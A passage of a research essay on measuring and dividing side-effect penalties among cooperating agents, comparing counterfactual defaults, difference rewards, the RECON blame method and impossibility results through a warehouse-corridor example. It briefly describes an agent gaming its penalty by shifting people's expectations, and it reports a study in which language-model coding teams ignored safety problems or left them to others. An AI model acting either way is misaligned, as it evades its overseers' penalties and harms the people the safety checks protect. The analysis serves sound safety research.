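The agent may also be able to change what people expect. If they learn from watching it, q moves towards p, and once q equals p the penalty is 2p(1 − p) again. An agent that broke vases often enough could eventually break them all without penalty. A designer can prevent this by recording expectations before deployment, but the recorded expectations become outdated as people's lives and surroundings change.

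Recording people's expectations is difficult anyway. A designer can ask the owner of a house about the vase and the front door, but not about things that nobody has thought of. A model that predicted people's expectations could fill some of the gaps, but it would have to predict what would surprise them in situations they had never considered. If it wrongly predicted that they would expect some harm, the agent would receive little or no penalty for causing it.

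## Side effects caused by several agents together

In the earlier examples, only one agent could break the vase, but in a team, harm can depend on what several agents do at once. Measuring that harm with a counterfactual that changes one agent's action at a time may attribute more harm to the team than it caused, or none at all.

Suppose two robots each carry a large shelf into a warehouse corridor at the same time, and people on foot can't get past. The harm is 1 if the corridor is impassable and 0 otherwise. With absence as the default, each robot's penalty is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred if that robot had been absent.

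When robots A and B each leave a large shelf in a narrow corridor, either shelf alone is enough to block the way. Removing one robot would still leave the other's shelf there, so each robot's penalty is 0, even though the harm is 1. In a wide corridor, people can squeeze past one shelf but not two. Removing either robot would clear the way, so each robot's penalty is 1, for a total of 2 for the same harm.

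A wrong total doesn't always matter for learning. Suppose each robot gains 0.4 points by using the corridor instead of going round. In the wide corridor, a robot that expects the other to be inside would gain 0.4 but receive a penalty of 1, so it goes round. One robot uses the corridor and there is no harm, which is the best outcome for the team.

The robots can get stuck in a pattern where both use the narrow corridor. Each then gets 0.4 with no penalty, and a robot that went round by itself would lose the 0.4 without clearing the way. The team's total is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, but it would be 0 if both went round. Another fixed default wouldn't help, because it would leave each robot's ranking of its own actions unchanged. Rewarding both robots with the team's total wouldn't help either, because a factored reward moves in the same direction as world utility when one agent changes its action alone,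 and both robots have to go round to clear the corridor.

### Other defaults in the same corridor

Now suppose the default is the robot's expected behaviour, and the robot brings a large shelf into the corridor with probability p. In the wide corridor with B inside, the average harm over A's possible actions is p, so A's penalty is 1 − p. If two robots each bring in a large shelf 90% of the time, their penalties total 0.2. If they each do so 10% of the time, the total is 1.8. The total equals the harm only if the two probabilities add up to 1. In the narrow corridor, B's shelf blocks the way whatever A does, so the average harm is 1 and A's penalty is still 0.

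*A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes a method that picks the default action at random from the agent's own stored experience. The method is meant to improve teamwork rather than reduce side effects. In the corridor example, it would give the same penalties on average, where p is the share of stored actions that block the way.

Impact penalties have the same difficulty if each robot has its own penalty. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, B's shelf is still there if A does nothing, and vice versa, so both robots' deviations are zero in the narrow corridor. A baseline in which both robots are idle would capture the harm, but the designer would still have to decide how to divide the penalty between the robots.

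The stepwise penalties do add up to the right total if the robots arrive at different times, but each robot's share depends on the order of arrival. In the narrow corridor, the first robot to enter gets a penalty of 1 and the second gets 0. In the wide corridor, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Averaging each agent's penalty over every possible order gives the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total into shares, which here is half for each robot.

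Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, name both situations. They hold an agent responsible for an outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. In one of their examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, so the harm requires two agents to act, as in the wide corridor. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion of responsibility*.

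The counterpart to the narrow corridor example is a case in which a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and a governor both support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have prevented the execution alone, which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

Jiang and Naumov's definition of responsibility is stricter than a difference reward. If A blocks the narrow corridor while B goes round, a difference reward with absence as the default penalizes A by 1. But A isn't responsible under their definition, because B might have gone in too, so A could not have guaranteed a clear corridor by staying out.

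### When another agent steps in

Letting the other agents respond to a robot's absence can remove the penalty even when that robot alone caused the harm. Suppose A alone carries a large shelf into the corridor, but B would have carried it there if A had been absent. If B's behaviour is held fixed, A's penalty is 1. If the episode is replayed without A and B can respond, B blocks the corridor with the shelf, so A's penalty is 0. B's penalty is also 0 because it never went near the corridor.

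*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team of models in which several regional agents pass their output to another agent, which writes the final report. Each regional agent's difference reward compares the score of the final report with the score of a report written without that agent's output. Training with this reward gave slightly worse clinical results than training with a shared reward. The paper's explanation is that the difference also reflects how well the writing agent compensates for the missing output, in a context unlike those it normally sees.

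*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) divides credit without replays. A language model reads the record of a single run and traces which agents' messages support each part of the result, and the method divides the credit on that basis. In a medical question-answering team of three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than running every possible subset of the team, and its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from those runs. A backup agent that never acted would get no credit or blame. The division of credit depends on the model's judgment of what supports what, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is a single correct answer.

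### Splitting a joint penalty

Agents that do their tasks well in isolation can still cause side effects together, because their training may not have covered each other's presence (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, 2024). RECON, a method from Rustagi and Saisubramanian's *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2025), addresses this by dividing a joint penalty among the agents.

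Each robot plans the best policy for its own task. A central program then calculates the joint penalty, R, for the states these policies lead to. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance set by the designer, the program works out how much of it to assign to each robot.

The program considers other states that the robot could have produced, changing only features that matter for the side effect and that the robot controls. In the warehouse, it changes only the size of the robot's shelf. It keeps the robots' positions the same, because moving a robot elsewhere would give no information about the effect of carrying large shelves together. The program also considers only states that the team could have reached from the start, unlike Wolpert and Tumer's clamping, which allows impossible states.

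From these states it takes the least harmful one, with penalty R_i^min. Robot i's blame is

b_i = ½ · [R* + ε + (R − R_i^min)]

where R* is the largest joint penalty possible and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program then rescales the blame so that the shares add up to the joint penalty:

share of robot i = R · b_i / (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n)

Finally, the robots plan again, and each uses its share of the penalty only to choose among policies that are equally good for the task.

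In both corridors, R and R* are 1. In the narrow corridor, robot A can't reduce the harm by taking a smaller shelf, so R − R_i^min is 0 and its blame is ½, ignoring ε. Robot B's blame is also ½. In the wide corridor, either robot could have reduced the harm to 0, so each has a blame of 1. After rescaling, each robot's share is half in both corridors.

After rescaling, the total is the same whichever default the designer uses. Suppose the designer replaced R_i^min with the average penalty over each robot's expected behaviour, and A blocks the wide corridor 90% of the time and B 10%. A's blame would be 0.55 and B's 0.95, giving them shares of 0.37 and 0.63, which still add up to 1. The default affects only how the total is divided, and here A gets the smaller share even though it is the robot that usually blocks the corridor.

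The R* term gives every robot a nonzero share whenever there is a penalty to divide. This helps in the narrow corridor, where the difference alone would give the program nothing to divide. But it also penalizes robots that did nothing wrong. Suppose A carries a large shelf into the narrow corridor and B carries a small one that people can easily pass. A's blame is 1 and B's is ½, so B receives a third of the penalty.

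| Situation | Absence as default | Expected behaviour as default | RECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor, two large shelves | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Wide corridor, two large shelves | 1 + 1 = 2 | (1 − p_A) + (1 − p_B) | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Narrow corridor, A's shelf large and B's small | 1 + 0 = 1 | (1 − p_A) + 0 | ⅔ + ⅓ = 1 |

Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend RECON to assign less blame to robots that are already doing their best, and it does. In a large team, though, these small shares add up. If 24 robots carried small shelves and one carried a large shelf that blocked the narrow corridor, the robot responsible would get 8% of the blame and the other 24 would get 92% between them. The robot with the large shelf would still have the highest individual share, so a designer could use RECON to decide which robot should change its plan first.

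### Testing RECON

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated worlds, with five layouts of each. Underwater robots collect chemical samples and can damage coral if several of them carry samples close to it. Kitchen robots make soup and have to keep ingredients away from the rubbish bins. Warehouse robots carry shelves through narrow corridors that people also use.

A robot's share describes only states that the current policies reach, so a robot that changes its policy may cause side effects the shares don't cover. *Generalised RECON* trains a model to predict the shares for other states. One version also trains on the counterfactual states.

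All versions of RECON consistently produced lower penalties than the two alternatives, a difference reward and a considerate reward. But with 100 agents in the kitchen, the most elaborate version took 288 minutes to plan, compared with 174 minutes for the difference reward.

The considerate reward, introduced in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), is an agent's own reward plus a weighted sum of the rewards that other agents can expect. The weights set how much the agent cares about the others. With a high enough weight, an agent might return a tool that others need instead of carrying it around all day. One version uses a starting-state baseline, comparing the others' expected rewards with those at the start and counting only losses. Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the method so that each robot considers the other robots' shares of the joint penalty.

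The methods were then tried on two wheeled robots, in a layout that made it impossible to avoid every side effect. The table gives the average percentage of states in which a side effect occurred, with the standard deviation.

| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| Generalised RECON, trained with counterfactual states | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

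RECON gives a large improvement. The difference reward did barely better than no mitigation, and the gap was much smaller than the variation between runs. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say the considerate reward did poorly because joint penalties are smaller in a small team, which makes each robot less cautious.

These results are weak evidence about difference rewards in general because the version tested subtracts the penalty in the most harmful state the robot could have produced, rather than the penalty with the robot removed or idle. If the robot's actual state counts among the options, a robot with a large shelf in the corridor is already doing the most harm it can, so the method compares that state with itself and the difference is zero. If only other states count, the difference can be higher, but never higher than the one RECON calculates from the least harmful state.

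For a single choice, using the most harmful state as a fixed default would not change how a robot ranks its own actions. It would get a penalty of 0 for a large shelf in the wide corridor and a credit of 1 for a small one. But the robots plan with penalties calculated for states they already reach. If they never reach the state with the small shelf, a penalty of 0 for the large one gives them no reason to change. This may partly explain why the difference reward had so little effect.

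The comparison can't show how much the default contributed, because RECON does more than use the least harmful state as its default. It also adds the R* term and rescales the shares, and the version in the robot test predicts penalties for new states. In the simulations, RECON beat the difference reward without those predictions, so they can't account for the whole advantage there. Isolating the default's effect would require running RECON with absence, the noop, expected behaviour and the least harmful state in turn, keeping everything else the same.

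The way penalties grow in the simulations is also a reason to use a method whose shares add up to the total harm. The penalties grow with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds little to the harm done by ten. With the scaling factors set to 1, ten robots cause a harm of log 11, about 2.40, and nine cause log 10, about 2.30. If absence were the default, each robot's penalty would be the difference, about 0.10, and the ten penalties would total 0.95, about 40% of the harm. An equal share would be 0.24 each.

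The robot test may differ in this respect. According to the project page for *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, the penalty applies when either robot or both carry boxes over marked spots. One robot can therefore cause a side effect, and can often avoid it, by itself.

### Fair shares and good incentives

Making the shares add up has a cost. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how to divide blame when a team does worse than it could have. They consider four requirements, which in the corridor amount to the following:

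- The shares add up to the harm.
- Robots that contribute equally pay the same.
- A robot that contributes nothing pays nothing.
- A robot never pays more for behaviour that leaves the team at least as well off, with the other robots' behaviour fixed.

They prove that no rule can meet all four requirements. The narrow corridor shows why. Suppose B's large shelf is blocking it. If A brings a small shelf, A contributes nothing and gets no penalty. If A brings a large one, the robots contribute equally and each gets half the penalty. But the corridor is impassable either way, so under the last requirement A should get the same penalty for both shelves.

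RECON meets the first two requirements here but not the others. It penalizes A for a third of the harm if A chooses a small shelf and half if A chooses a large one, although the choice makes no difference to anyone. This can be useful because it gives A a reason to choose the small shelf, and B can then clear the corridor by doing the same. But if B has broken down and can't move, choosing the small shelf achieves nothing.

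Half shares can also be too small. Suppose the wide corridor saves each robot 0.6 points instead of 0.4. With half shares, each robot goes in because it gains 0.6 and loses only 0.5, and the team gets 0.2 in total. With absence as the default, a robot that expects to find the other inside would lose 1 by going in, so it would go round and the team would get 0.6. RECON avoids this trade-off by putting the task first, but a designer who weighs RECON's shares against the task reward would face it.

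Penalizing every robot for an equal share of the harm, whatever it did, would meet every requirement except the third. But in the wide corridor, each robot would again be penalized for half the harm, so both would still go in. Each robot's incentives would match the team's exactly only if the robots also split equally the points they save. Each would then receive the shared score divided by the number of robots, which has all the noise that difference rewards were designed to remove.

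*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) finds a similar conflict in dividing credit. In its model, a creator chooses among several ways of producing the same result, and a rule divides the result's value among everyone who contributed. Suppose a programmer can build a feature on a colleague's library or write a worse version alone. The version with the library is worth 100, all of it due to the library, and the version written alone is worth 1. If the rule gives credit only for contributions to the version that gets built, the programmer gets 0 for using the library and 1 for working alone.

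Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that if a rule's shares add up to the whole value and overlapping contributions never earn extra credit, the rule has to ignore the unused alternatives. If people who couldn't contribute to any version must also get nothing, no such rule can always lead the creator to the best version. Without the condition on overlap, a rule can do this by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version. This ties each person's share to the total, as the equal charge does in the corridor.

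### Giving one agent the decision

A designer can make one agent answerable for preventing the harm, instead of dividing the harm among the agents afterwards. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that this is sometimes the only way to avoid shared responsibility. It proves that if agents act in turn, knowing everything the others have done, and no outcome can leave two of them responsible, the process must always end up giving a single agent the whole decision. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. In the warehouse, that agent could be a dispatcher that decides which shelves enter the corridor.

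*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with language models. In one task, a project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's program did. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

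Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't eliminate this difference. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

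Naumov and Tao analyse outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. Srinivasan and colleagues distinguish this from what they measure, which is whether an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team. Their experiments changed the agents' instructions and organization, not their rewards, so they don't compare defaults. The results do suggest that penalizing each agent correctly might not be enough if no agent checks for the harm.

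Appointing a lead is easiest when one designer controls the whole team. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that separate agents serving different users in a shared setting often do worse than a single coordinator. According to the paper, a team lead can help in controlled settings, but shared workspaces may not have one. If the two robots in the corridor belonged to different companies, the companies would first need to agree on who could tell the robots to wait.
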